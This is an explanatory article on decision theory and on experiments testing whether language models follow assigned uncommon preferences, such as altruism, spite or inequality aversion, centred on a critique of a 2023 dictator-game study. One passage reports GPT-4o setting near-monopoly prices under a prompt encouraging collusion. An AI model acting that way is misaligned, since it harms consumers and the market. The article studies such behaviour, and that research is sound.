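# Do language models choose rationally when given uncommon preferences?

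## What it means to choose rationally under a given preference

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People use them to write, to answer questions and, increasingly, to make choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, mention negotiation, lending and advice to households on saving. Economists use the word "principal" for a person or organisation on whose behalf someone else chooses.

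A principal can assign a model a common preference, such as earning as much as possible, or an uncommon one, such as earning as much as possible for the other side. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether models' choices serve uncommon preferences as well as common ones. That year, a team assigned models four preferences in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division, and reported that the models had trouble with the less common ones. Judging such results requires some decision theory, because a model's choices can be perfectly consistent and still serve a preference other than the one it was assigned.

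### Preference, utility and the money pump

A preference is a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two basic conditions for a rational preference. Completeness means that the chooser can rank any two options or judge them equally good. Transitivity means that if C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A.

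Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires completeness, the ability to compare any two options. It is doubtful, for example, that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. The problem doesn't arise for an economist who infers preferences from choices, since the chooser has to pick something.

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preference is complete and transitive. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 describe the same ranking. Rational choice means choosing the available option that ranks highest under the given preference.

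Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, shows how someone with intransitive preferences can lose money. A job candidate in 1955 holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because each offers more prestige for slightly less pay, but she prefers C to A because C pays much more. She pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. She now holds A again but has $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades. No utility function can represent her preferences, because A's utility would have to be higher than itself.

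A candidate who sees all the offers coming can escape this version. She knows that she would pay to swap B for A at the end, so she stops at C. Gustafsson replies with a different series of offers. The dean first asks for a small fee to let her keep A. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B, and if she refuses that, to swap A for C. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would accept C at the last step, so she would accept B at the step before, since she prefers B to C. If she refuses the fee, then, she will end up with B, and she prefers A minus a small fee to B. So she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by declining every offer.

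*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work by Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showing that an adversary can also use trades of this kind to exploit language models' intransitive rankings.

### Choices that involve chance

For gambles, the standard rule is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the gamble's expected utility:

EU = p₁ × u(o₁) + p₂ × u(o₂) + … + pₙ × u(oₙ)

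Here the o's are the outcomes, the p's are their probabilities, and u is the chooser's utility function. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing between a guaranteed $5 and a 10 per cent chance of $100. Three choosers might work it out as follows.

| Chooser | Utility of x dollars | Sure $5 | 10% chance of $100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
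| Risk-neutral | x | 5 | 10 | gamble |
| Risk-averse | √x | 2.24 | 1 | sure $5 |
| Wants less money | −x | −5 | −10 | sure $5 |

The risk-neutral chooser considers only the gamble's average payoff, which is $10. The risk-averse chooser values money by its square root, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before, and the gamble is worth only as much as a sure $1. This chooser would take a sure $10 over the gamble (a value of 3.16 against 1), which fits the definition of risk aversion as preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. Tak and colleagues model attitudes to risk with powers like the square root, which is a power of 0.5. A power of 1 is risk-neutral, and lower powers are more risk-averse. In this example the choice flips at a power of about 0.77.

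The third chooser wants to end up with as little money as possible, and is fully rational. Decision theorists of this school judge whether a person's choices fit their preferences. They leave open which desires a person ought to have, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the account as minimal. The third chooser would be irrational only if they failed to act on their preference, for instance by taking $10 when $5 was on offer. Gustafsson's money pump argument also applies, because it requires a loss in something the chooser cares about, and this chooser would lose by having to accept money.

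In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences over gambles fit the formula. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and they must satisfy two more axioms. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that adding the same third possibility to two gambles, with the same probability, doesn't change how they rank.

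Many people violate the independence axiom without seeming foolish. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of 100 tickets. People often prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But if the 66 tickets that pay $2,400 under both options are changed to pay nothing, many of the same people switch and prefer 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 that pay $2,400. Someone who violates independence departs from expected utility theory, but whether that is a fault is still disputed, and the same dispute applies to language models' scores on "rationality" tests.

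### How a language model comes to choose

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Post-training then turns this model into a helpful assistant with a fairly stable character. The user's prompt describes the situation and the options, and sometimes assigns a persona, which is a character or type of person for the model to adopt.

The model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

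P(token i) = exp(scoreᵢ / T) ÷ the sum of exp(scoreⱼ / T) over all tokens j

The model then draws a token at random with these probabilities. T is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. Suppose the answer must be "A" or "B", and A's score is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1 the model answers A about 73 per cent of the time, at 0.5 about 88 per cent, and close to zero almost always. Buchanan and Foster point out that economists have long used the same formula, with utilities in place of scores, for people whose choices vary from one occasion to the next. Because the draw is random, a single odd answer may be due to chance, so a careful experimenter asks the same question many times.

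Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the answer then also depends on that text. Tak and colleagues tested several model families on the four axioms and found that models complied more often with reasoning switched on. When not told what to aim for, the reasoning models tended to maximise expected gains, though the detailed estimates come from one small model, Qwen3-4B. Buchanan and Foster limited their twelve models to a single token, with no reasoning, and found all of them risk-averse.

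### Testing consistency from choices alone

An observer who cannot see a chooser's ranking directly can still test whether any ranking would explain the choices. A preference inferred from choices is called a revealed preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the method to Paul Samuelson in 1938. In the usual experiment, a chooser divides a budget between two goods, then does so again at different prices. If the chooser buys one bundle when they could have afforded another, the observer infers that they consider the first at least as good.

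The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this to chains of comparisons. If the choices rank bundle X at least as high as bundle Y, directly or through a chain, the chooser must never buy Y when X costs less. For example, suppose a chooser has 100 points to spend in each of two rounds. In round one, a unit of meat costs 1 point and a unit of tomatoes costs 2, and the chooser buys 20 of meat and 40 of tomatoes. In round two, the prices swap, and the chooser buys 40 of meat and 20 of tomatoes. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 80 points, so each round ranks the chosen bundle above the other, and the two choices together violate GARP.

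Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains them all. He also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how close choices come to satisfying GARP. To compute it, one multiplies every budget by the same fraction when deciding which options were affordable. The index is the largest fraction that removes all the contradictions. The meat and tomato choices above score 0.8, and perfectly consistent choices score 1.

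In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model long since replaced. The model made 25 budget choices in each of four areas (risk, payments now or later, money for itself or another player, and food), and the team repeated each set 100 times. Its average scores lay between 0.997 and 0.999, against 0.963 to 0.985 for human participants. The test was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

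However, this consistency depended on how the choices were presented. When Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, which didn't change the options, the average score for dividing money with another player fell from 0.997 to 0.698. When they offered eleven ready-made options instead of a free division, the food score fell to 0.780. People's scores also fell in some areas, but by less.

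Later models do well on the basic version. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports averages from 0.953 to 1.000 for GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models across risk and social choices. Results are more mixed outside budget tasks. Buchanan and Foster tested models available in June 2026 on pairs of investments and found almost perfect transitivity, but moving an option to another place in the list could change the value implied by a model's scores. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on moral dilemmas and found that only 36 of 60 sets of choices fitted a single order of moral principles. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12. Personas may also matter. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. A consistency score therefore describes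 a model's choices in a particular kind of task, under a particular prompt.

The budget test also relies on Afriat's well-behaved utility functions, in which more is better. This assumption matters for uncommon preferences. A chooser who must spend all 100 points but wants as few units of food as possible would buy the more expensive good each time. At the prices above, that means 50 units of tomatoes in round one and 50 units of meat in round two. These choices are right for the preference, but each bundle would have cost only 50 points in the other round, so the index is 0.5, far below the scores of ordinary people. A low score can therefore mean either that the chooser is choosing irrationally or that its preference doesn't fit the test's assumption.

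### Consistent with what?

A high score shows that some preference explains the choices, but not that it is the right one. Andrews, who would like developers to use such tests in training, says explicitly that a perfect score could reflect any preference.

*Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants protection from rain. The user likes an umbrella and a raincoat equally, a jacket less, and a laptop and keys least. One software agent ranks the raincoat and umbrella together at the top and everything else together below. This agent is rational because its ranking is complete and transitive, but it treats the jacket and keys as equally good, while the user prefers the jacket. A second agent ranks all five items strictly, with the raincoat first. Its ranking never contradicts the user's strict preferences, which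 Karnysheva and colleagues call partial alignment. The agent is not fully aligned, because it always picks the raincoat over the umbrella even though the user likes them equally.

Choices about money can also be consistent without following the assigned preference. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5-Turbo to choose what it liked best, and its choices put almost equal weight on its own payment and the other player's. If a principal had asked it to care only about the other player, the same choices would have kept their consistency score of 0.997 but failed the assignment. Consistency can be measured from the choices alone, while fidelity is how well the choices match the assigned preference, so measuring it requires stating that preference first. Choices that faithfully follow a complete and transitive preference fit a single ranking, but choices that fit a single ranking may follow a different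 one from the ranking that the principal assigned.

It is also hard to infer a preference from choices. In the table above, the risk-averse chooser and the one who wants less money both took the $5. A risk-neutral chooser who believed that the chance of $100 was only 3 per cent would have taken it too, since the gamble would then be worth $3 on average. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) makes the general point that different preferences can explain the same choice if beliefs also differ. Further questions can separate these choosers. For example, if each could have either $5 or $10 for certain, only the one who wants less money would take the $5.

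When a language model's choices fit an assigned preference, the most important rival explanation is that the model would have made the same choices anyway. An assigned preference is one that the principal gives the model through instructions, examples or training. A default preference is the one that the model's choices reveal when nobody has assigned one. Where the two agree, a model that follows its instructions and a model that ignores them behave identically. A reasoning model told to maximise its expected winnings would probably take the gamble in the table, but based on the evidence of Tak and colleagues, it would probably have done so without the instruction. To test whether the instruction had any effect, an experimenter has to assign a preference that ranks the options differently from the default.

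## Five ways a preference can be uncommon

In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) assigned GPT models four preferences in the dictator game and classed two as uncommon: maximising the two players' joint income, and maximising the other player's income (altruism). They wrote that equality and self-interest are the most common preferences in game theory and that altruism "hardly ever occurs". They cited a book on game theory but gave no figures, so they may have meant that few people are altruists, or that few game theorists write about altruists. Neither fact would by itself explain why a language model might have difficulty acting on altruism, since a model learns from text and from later training.

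A preference can be uncommon in at least five senses:

- Few people hold it.
- It falls outside the standard model in economics, in which people care only about their own payoff and maximise expected utility.
- Few texts describe it or show someone acting on it.
- It conflicts with the character that post-training gives an assistant.
- Its structure is unusual. It may be satiable, so that beyond some point more is no better. It may be incomplete, so that it leaves some options unranked. Or it may rank less above more.

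### Preferences about two people's money

Most of the experiments concern how a chooser weighs their own payoff, x, against another person's payoff, y.

| Preference | Utility | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | x | Get as much as possible |
| Joint income | x + y | Make the total as large as possible |
| Pure altruism | y | Get the other person as much as possible, whatever it costs |
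| Spite | x − y | Finish as far ahead of the other person as possible |
| Inequality aversion | x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0) | Get money, but dislike any gap, whoever is ahead |

*A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) proposed the formula for inequality aversion. "Max" means the larger of the two numbers in the brackets, so at most one of the two penalties applies. α is the utility the chooser loses for each dollar they are behind, and β is the utility they lose for each dollar they are ahead. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, a chooser who gets $9 while the other person gets $2 has a utility of 9 − 0.5 × 7, or 5.5. That is less than the 6 they would get from an equal split of $12.

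Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that β, which measures how much they mind being ahead, is at least 0 but below 1. At 0.5, someone who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. At 1, they would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt considered very implausible. A β below 0 describes someone who enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believed that such people exist but left them out because they would have almost no effect on the outcomes of the experiments they studied.

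A review of the field, Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, uses a more general formula:

U = (1 − w) × x + w × y

Here w is the weight on the other person's payoff, and it can differ depending on whether the chooser is behind or ahead. The chooser is selfish if both weights are 0 and maximises joint income if both are 0.5. Inequality-averse people have a negative weight when behind and a positive one when ahead.

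Fehr and Charness let w range strictly between −1 and 1. This excludes pure altruism, which needs a weight of exactly 1. It also excludes spite in the strict sense of x − y, because even a weight of −1 gives 2x − y, in which the chooser's own payoff still counts twice as much as the other person's. The "altruists" and "spiteful" people in this research are therefore milder than the characters in the table, which matters for any claim about how rare those characters are.

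### How common these preferences are among people

In the ordinary dictator game, people give about 20 per cent of the money on average. About a third give nothing, and about a fifth give half. These figures don't show what kind of preference each person has. Someone who gives a little may want the other person to have more, or may want to narrow the gap between them.

The economist Rudolf Kerschbamer developed a test in 2015 to separate such motives. People make a long series of choices between an equal split and some unequal alternative. The chooser is ahead in some of the alternatives and behind in others, and the price of helping or harming the other person varies. Fehr and Charness collected the test's results from five student samples in Austria, Germany and Poland, and four broader samples in Denmark, Germany and the United States.

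| Type | Share of students | Share of broader samples |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 29–58% | 5–20% |
| Inequality-averse | 7–12% | 23–68% |
| Altruistic | 28–50% | 12–47% |
| Spiteful | 2–10% | 8–14% |

Self-interest is thus fairly uncommon among people, even though Fehr and Schmidt said almost all economic models assumed it. It is a minority preference in every one of the broader samples.

The figures for altruism seem to contradict Fan and colleagues' remark that it hardly ever occurs, but the two use different definitions. The test counts people as altruistic if they put a positive weight on the other person's payoff when ahead, when behind or both, and a negative weight in neither case. Many people meet this standard when helping costs them little. In an experiment by Charness and Rabin (2002), half of the students chose 375 for themselves and 750 for the other person over 400 each, giving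 up 25 so that the other person could gain 350. When helping cost nothing, 69 per cent helped. Fan and colleagues' altruist would give up everything to get the other player one more dollar. Such people may be very rare, but the table doesn't count them separately.

The numbers also depend on the method. Three studies in Denmark and Switzerland let an algorithm find the groups instead of fixing the types beforehand. It found altruistic, inequality-averse and mainly selfish groups, but no spiteful group, because the spiteful people were few and differed too much from each other. The rules of the game also matter. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, combined the evidence from more than a hundred experiments. Grech and co-authors later sorted these experiments by procedure and concluded that it probably affects how much people give. In some experiments, half of the participants are dictators.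 In others, everyone gives and receives at the same time, or everyone decides but only half of the decisions count. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of reproductions, a re-analysis by Zhang and Ortmann (2014) upheld most of Engel's results but found that people give less when the rules also allow them to take money.

Many people can share a preference by name and still rank outcomes differently. Cappelen and colleagues (2007) had people invest money at rates of return that depended on luck, then divide the proceeds. They estimated that 44 per cent of participants thought an equal division fair, 38 per cent thought shares should depend on how much each person had invested, and 18 per cent thought each person should keep what their investment had produced, regardless of luck. "Be fair" would be a common preference to assign to a model, but the principal would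 have to specify which kind of fairness they meant before anyone could judge whether the model had followed it.

### Outside expected utility

Inequality-averse people depart from the standard model because they care about someone else's payoff, but people who care only about their own payoff can also depart from it by evaluating gambles differently. Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, models people who give extra weight to results that fall short of what the gamble is worth to them. The model has one more parameter than expected utility. Gul calls it β, but we call it d to avoid confusion with Fehr and Schmidt's β.

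Suppose a gamble is worth v to the chooser. Any outcome with a utility above v is elating and any outcome below v is disappointing. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, show that v is the one number for which the following holds:

expected elation = (1 + d) × expected disappointment

Expected elation is the average amount by which the outcome exceeds v, counting shortfalls as zero, and expected disappointment is the average shortfall, counting gains as zero. Expected elation must be 1 + d times expected disappointment. If d is 0, this is ordinary expected utility. If d is negative, the chooser seeks elation and will accept likely disappointment for a chance at it.

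Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, give an equivalent method that makes the arithmetic easier. One takes a weighted average of the outcomes, counting the probability of each disappointing outcome 1 + d times. For a 10 per cent chance of $100, with every dollar worth the same, the result is:

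v = 10 ÷ (1 + 0.9 × d)

The gamble is worth $10 when d is 0, $5.26 when d is 1, and $3.57 when d is 2. Someone choosing between this gamble and a sure $5 would switch to the sure money once d passed about 1.1. They would then make the same choice as someone whose utility is the square root of money, but for a different reason.

In the first pair of Maurice Allais's lotteries, with d at 1 and every dollar worth the same, the gamble with one losing ticket in a hundred is worth about $2,385, so the chooser takes the certain $2,400. In the second pair, the chooser takes 33 tickets that pay $2,500, worth about $494, over 34 tickets that pay $2,400, worth about $492. This common pattern violates independence, so a chooser with a square-root utility function could not make both choices.

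The preference behind these choices is complete and transitive, and it always ranks more money above less. It is uncommon only by the standards of a particular theory, and is easy to recognise in everyday life. Bellini and colleagues describe someone who must commit to an activity before knowing how busy the week will be. Rock climbing is wonderful in a quiet week and miserable in a busy one, while a run is tolerable either way, so a disappointment-averse person tends to choose the run.

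### Text and trained character

Language models learn about preferences from what people write, and people write about some preferences more than others. Moralists and novelists have long praised people who give up everything for others, so pure altruism is probably far more common in writing than in experiments.

A text can praise altruism without showing how an altruist would choose between two particular sums of money. Descriptions of a preference may therefore differ in frequency from examples of choices that follow from it. A model's training data may include many stories about saints but few in which a saint chooses between specific payoffs. The reverse may be true of disappointment aversion, since the technical term is rare outside economics but stories about people who play safe because they fear disappointment are not.

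Developers rarely publish the text they train their leading models on, so outsiders can't easily check what it contains. It is safer to assume that it includes the standard experiments. Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* that training text may already cover the classic games, so good results could partly reflect memory. A model may have learned the usual discussion of the dictator game, including the preferences that usually appear in it, but memory would help it less with an unusual preference in the same game.

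A preference can also be uncommon because it conflicts with the helpful and harmless character that post-training gives a model. Villains' aims conflict with that character, but villains are common in fiction, so a model has plenty of examples of how they think and choose. If it played a villain badly, a lack of examples would probably not be the reason.

Self-interest may be another case of this conflict, even though economists treat it as the normal preference. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o, now an old model, cooperated too much in standard economic games to be maximising its own payoff. It also consistently favoured other people over itself in dilemmas about self-driving cars. Lu and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness and harmlessness may be responsible, but they didn't compare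 the model with a version that lacked this training. However, when GPT-4o set prices against a competing seller, under a prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion, it charged close to monopoly prices. "Kind to others" is therefore too simple a description of the character that an assigned preference might conflict with.

### Unusual structure

Someone who needs $1,000 for the rent and has no use for more has a satiable preference. Their utility from x dollars is x up to 1,000 and stays at 1,000 above that. A sure $1,000 has a utility of 1,000, while a 99 per cent chance of a million dollars has an expected utility of only 990, so they should take the sure money. This person cares only about their own payoff and maximizes expected utility. An observer who assumes that more money is always better would think the choice extremely timid.

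Inequality aversion is also satiable with respect to the other person's income. If their own income is fixed, an inequality-averse person becomes happier as the other person's income rises to match theirs, and less happy as it rises further. Inequality aversion was the most common type in three of the four broader samples, so a preference can have an unusual structure even if many people hold it.

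A preference for less over more, such as wanting to end up with as little money as possible, is the opposite of the preference in nearly every example a model will have been trained on.

An incomplete preference is harder to test. Suppose a charity's board cannot rank a reading programme against a clinic. If the board considered the two equally good, adding one more pupil to the reading programme would make it the better option, but a board with no ranking may still be unable to rank them after that improvement. A model acting for this board can pick either one without error, so a single choice between them doesn't show whether the model is following the board's preference. The tester can only look for choices the preference rules out, such as taking the original reading programme when the larger one was available.

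### Menus that tell preferences apart

Suppose a model can choose among three divisions of money, (6,6), (9,2) and (3,10), where the first number is its own payoff. The formulas give the following utilities.

| Preference | (6,6) | (9,2) | (3,10) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 6 | 9 | 3 | (9,2) |
| Spite | 0 | 7 | −7 | (9,2) |
| Joint income | 12 | 11 | 13 | (3,10) |
| Pure altruism | 6 | 2 | 10 | (3,10) |
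| Inequality aversion (α = 1, β = 0.5) | 6 | 5.5 | −4 | (6,6) |

A model told to be spiteful may pick (9,2) because it is following the instruction or because it is maximizing its own payoff. A second menu, (6,6) against (5,1), distinguishes the two. A self-interested chooser takes (6,6) for the extra dollar, while a spiteful one gives up that dollar and takes (5,1) to finish four dollars ahead of the other person. A third menu, (6,6) against (1,7), distinguishes altruism from a preference for the highest joint income. An altruist takes (1,7) because the other person gets 7 instead of 6, while a chooser who cares about the total takes (6,6) because it adds up to 12 instead of 8.

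Each of the five preferences produces a different pattern of choices across the three menus, but a preference is not the only possible explanation for a pattern. The inequality-averse chooser picks (6,6) every time, but so would a model that always names the first option if (6,6) were always listed first, so the experimenter has to shuffle the order. Weak versions of a preference are also easy to miss. Someone who puts a weight of 0.1 on the other person's payoff makes the same choices on all three menus as a completely selfish person. So does someone with the average weights that Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) estimated from dictator games, which were 0.39 when ahead and −0.27 when behind. Fehr and Charness therefore recommend using many menus that vary the cost of helping or harming the other person.

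An advantage of the dictator game is that the other player cannot respond. When the outcome also depends on what other people do, even a strong preference may not show in someone's choices. Fehr and Charness give the example of two people who compete to accept an offer of 3 per cent of a sum of money. Each would refuse anything below 40 per cent if alone. But if each expects the other to accept, refusing cannot prevent the unequal division, so both accept and appear entirely selfish.

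Fan and colleagues' own menus vary in how well they distinguish one preference from another. With the dictator's income first, the option meant for equality was ($300, $300), the one for joint income ($400, $300), the one for self-interest ($500, $100) and the one for altruism ($100, $500), although the paper prints the last two the other way round, apparently by mistake. The models always chose between the option that matched their assigned preference and one of the other three. A spiteful player would have chosen ($500, $100) every time, so a perfect score for self-interest fits spite equally well. An inequality-averse player with a β above one third would have passed the whole test for joint income. None of the other four preferences favours the altruistic option over any of the alternatives, so repeatedly choosing it would be much better evidence that the instruction had worked.

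## How models handled four assigned preferences in the dictator game

Fan and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could replace people in game experiments. They released their paper in December 2023 and presented it at AAAI 2024, an artificial intelligence conference. They tested three models that OpenAI has since replaced: GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.

The researchers divided rationality into desire, belief and action. A desire is a utility function, and a belief is the probabilities a player assigns to whatever is uncertain, such as the opponent's next move. A rational player takes the action with the highest expected utility.

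Fan and colleagues used "preference" to mean something abstract, such as altruism, from which the player has to work out each option's utility. They chose the dictator game to test this step alone. The recipient must accept, so the dictator doesn't need beliefs about what the recipient will do. The game also makes sense under many preferences.

### The 2023 experiment

Each preference had one short description. For altruism, the model was to have "a stronger preference for another player's interest" and maximise that player's income. The descriptions of self-interest and joint income (which Fan and colleagues call common interest) followed the same pattern. For equality, the model was to prefer fairness and hate inequality, but it was given nothing to maximise.

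Each preference also had an option designed to suit it.

| Option designed for | Dictator gets | Recipient gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | $300 | $300 | $600 |
| Joint income | $400 | $300 | $700 |
| Self-interest | $500 | $100 | $600 |
| Altruism | $100 | $500 | $600 |

For each preference, Fan and colleagues paired the matching option with each of the other three and repeated each of these three pairs ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Each model therefore made 30 choices under each preference, and got the following numbers right.

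| Assigned preference | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Self-interest | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Joint income | 12 | 29 | 29 |
| Altruism | 1 | 24 | 30 |

Fan and colleagues concluded that language models can form clear desires from a text prompt but "struggle to build desires from uncommon preferences".

The paper's misprint in the payoffs for self-interest and altruism probably doesn't affect these scores. If the scoring had contained the same mistake, GPT-4's perfect score for self-interest would mean that it gave away $500 every time it was told to maximise its own income. In an example elsewhere in the paper, the self-interested dictator also takes $500. All four pairs might instead list the recipient first, though this is less likely. In that case, the joint-income option paid the dictator $300 and the recipient $400.

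GPT-3 scored low under both altruism and joint income, but in different ways. Under altruism, it got only 1 of 30 choices right, which random guessing would almost never produce. In the other 29, it took the option that paid the dictator more, as a selfish player would. Under joint income, it got 12 of 30 right. Random guessing would do that badly about 18 per cent of the time, so these choices could have been guesses, but they weren't selfish. In the ten choices where the alternative was the altruistic option, GPT-3 took the altruistic option five times, which left the dictator with only $100. A return to self-interest would therefore explain only the altruism score.

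### Confused numbers and confused preferences

Fan and colleagues also examined the models' written explanations in one case, where a model assigned altruism chose between the altruistic option and the joint-income option. GPT-3 mixed up the numbers. GPT-3.5 assumed that the option with the higher joint income also gave the recipient more, which was false for this pair. GPT-4 picked the right option and explained the choice correctly.

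They added that GPT-3 never confused numbers under a common preference, and suggested that a model's mathematical ability may depend on the preference it has to act on. However, the common preferences needed less mathematics. To follow self-interest, a model only has to compare two numbers, such as $500 and $300. To follow joint income, it has to add up the amounts in each option and compare the totals, which were always $700 and $600. A model that was bad at addition would do worse on joint income even if that preference were common.

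Altruism, like self-interest, requires no addition. The model again compares two numbers, but they are the recipient's income instead of the dictator's. This makes self-interest against altruism the fairest comparison in the experiment. GPT-3 scored 30 on self-interest and 1 on altruism, GPT-3.5 scored 30 and 24, and GPT-4 scored 30 on both. Arithmetic cannot explain why the two older models scored lower on altruism.

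The mistake in GPT-3.5's explanation doesn't account for all of its errors. Four of its six errors under altruism came when the alternative was the joint-income option, where confusing the recipient's income with the total would lead to the wrong choice. The other two came when the alternative was the self-interested option. Both options then totaled $600, so a model comparing totals would have had no reason to prefer either.

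### What the scores support

GPT-4, the best model available at the time, made 119 correct choices out of 120. Its one error came when it was assigned the joint income preference and the alternative was the altruistic option. In this experiment, two older models had trouble with one or both of the uncommon preferences, but GPT-4 had almost none, so the results don't support the claim that language models in general have trouble with them.

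GPT-4's success is also limited evidence. A model that erred in 9.5 per cent of such choices would still get 30 out of 30 about one time in twenty. More importantly, the 30 choices were three questions repeated ten times each. Repetition measures how consistently a model answers the same question, but not whether it would follow altruism with other sums of money or under another description. Fan and colleagues used only one description per preference, and the one for altruism refers to "another player", an odd way to describe the only other person in the game. This wording may have caused part of the trouble.

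The paper doesn't report a condition without an assigned preference, so we can't tell how much the instructions changed the choices. GPT-3 might have chosen the selfish option anyway. The paper acknowledges that its analysis is rough and needs more comparisons.

Their other experiments suggest that GPT-4 had more trouble with a harder game than with uncommon preferences. It acted on pure altruism without error in the dictator game, but mostly failed to act on ordinary self-interest in the ring-network game. In that game, each player wants to maximise their own payoff. The opponent has one action that always gives them a higher payoff, so the player should predict that action and choose the best response to it. When asked directly for its choice, GPT-4 was right 10 per cent of the time with one set of payoffs and never with the other three. When Fan and colleagues first asked it to predict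 the opponent's action, it predicted correctly at least 95 per cent of the time but chose the best response only 60 to 75 per cent of the time. When they told it the opponent's action, it always chose the best response.

Later papers often repeat the conclusion without the scores. Feng and colleagues write in their survey that the models' choices under altruism had low consistency with that preference, but they don't mention GPT-4's perfect score. They contrast this with studies in which models did follow assigned preferences, such as Guo (2023), where a GPT model instructed to care about fairness made higher offers and was more likely to reject unfair ones. They also describe a 2023 experiment in which Mao and colleagues had models bid for water in an auction, each with an assigned profession, personality and background. Human judges gave the models low ratings for staying in character.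 These personas weren't necessarily uncommon, so complexity may be a separate source of difficulty.

Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, drew almost the opposite lesson from the same dictator game, citing it as evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prefer options with higher values. They then tested 19 other models, most of them small. They gave each model three options worth 5, 10 and 20 points, in every arrangement of labels and values, and measured how likely it was to call each one "best". The probability of "best" rose clearly with the points in only five of the models. Larger models did better, while smaller ones tended to respond to the labels. These models are also outdated, but they show that a weak model can fail even to prefer more points to fewer.

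### Horton's endowed preferences

The economist John Horton had already tried something similar in January 2023. He "endowed" versions of GPT-3 with a preference and had them play dictator games from Charness and Rabin's 2002 study of human participants. His endowments were shorter and more absolute than Fan and colleagues' descriptions. One was "You only care about your own payoff". The others made the model care only about fairness between the players, or only about their total payoff.

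*The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2023) reports that the endowments had the expected effects in newer versions of GPT-3 and no effect in older ones. This fits the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in Fan and colleagues' experiment. It also suggests that even GPT-3 models could follow a preference for the highest total under some conditions, although the two experiments differed in their wording and payoffs.

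Horton has since redone the work with two co-authors. The February 2026 revision of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek, which are newer than Fan and colleagues' models but well behind the best models of 2026. Each model played six games 100 times under each assigned preference, at a temperature of 1. The models followed the assigned preferences almost perfectly.

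GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek tended to choose the highest total payoff even without an assigned preference, so their success under the "total payoff" preference is weak evidence that they followed it. Their switch to selfish choices under the "own payoff" preference is much better evidence. Llama-3-70B was more selfish by default, so for that model the "total payoff" preference was the informative test.

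The most interesting exception came in the game Berk23. In Charness and Rabin's version, the dictator can either take 200 and give the other player 800, or leave both players with nothing. All of the human dictators took the 200. A dictator who cares only about equality should leave both with nothing, because the gap between them is then zero instead of 600. DeepSeek and Llama-3-70B did not do this when assigned a preference for fairness.

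Equality is one of the two preferences that Fan and colleagues called common, and all of their models followed it perfectly. In their experiment, that meant choosing $300 for each player, as many fair-minded people would, whereas in Berk23 it meant destroying everyone's money. The difficulty may depend on how unusual the required choice is, as well as how unusual the preference is. Another possibility is that the two models understood "fairness" differently, since many people would deny that it is fair to leave someone with nothing when they could have had 800. An instruction to make the difference between the payoffs as small as possible would have separated these explanations.

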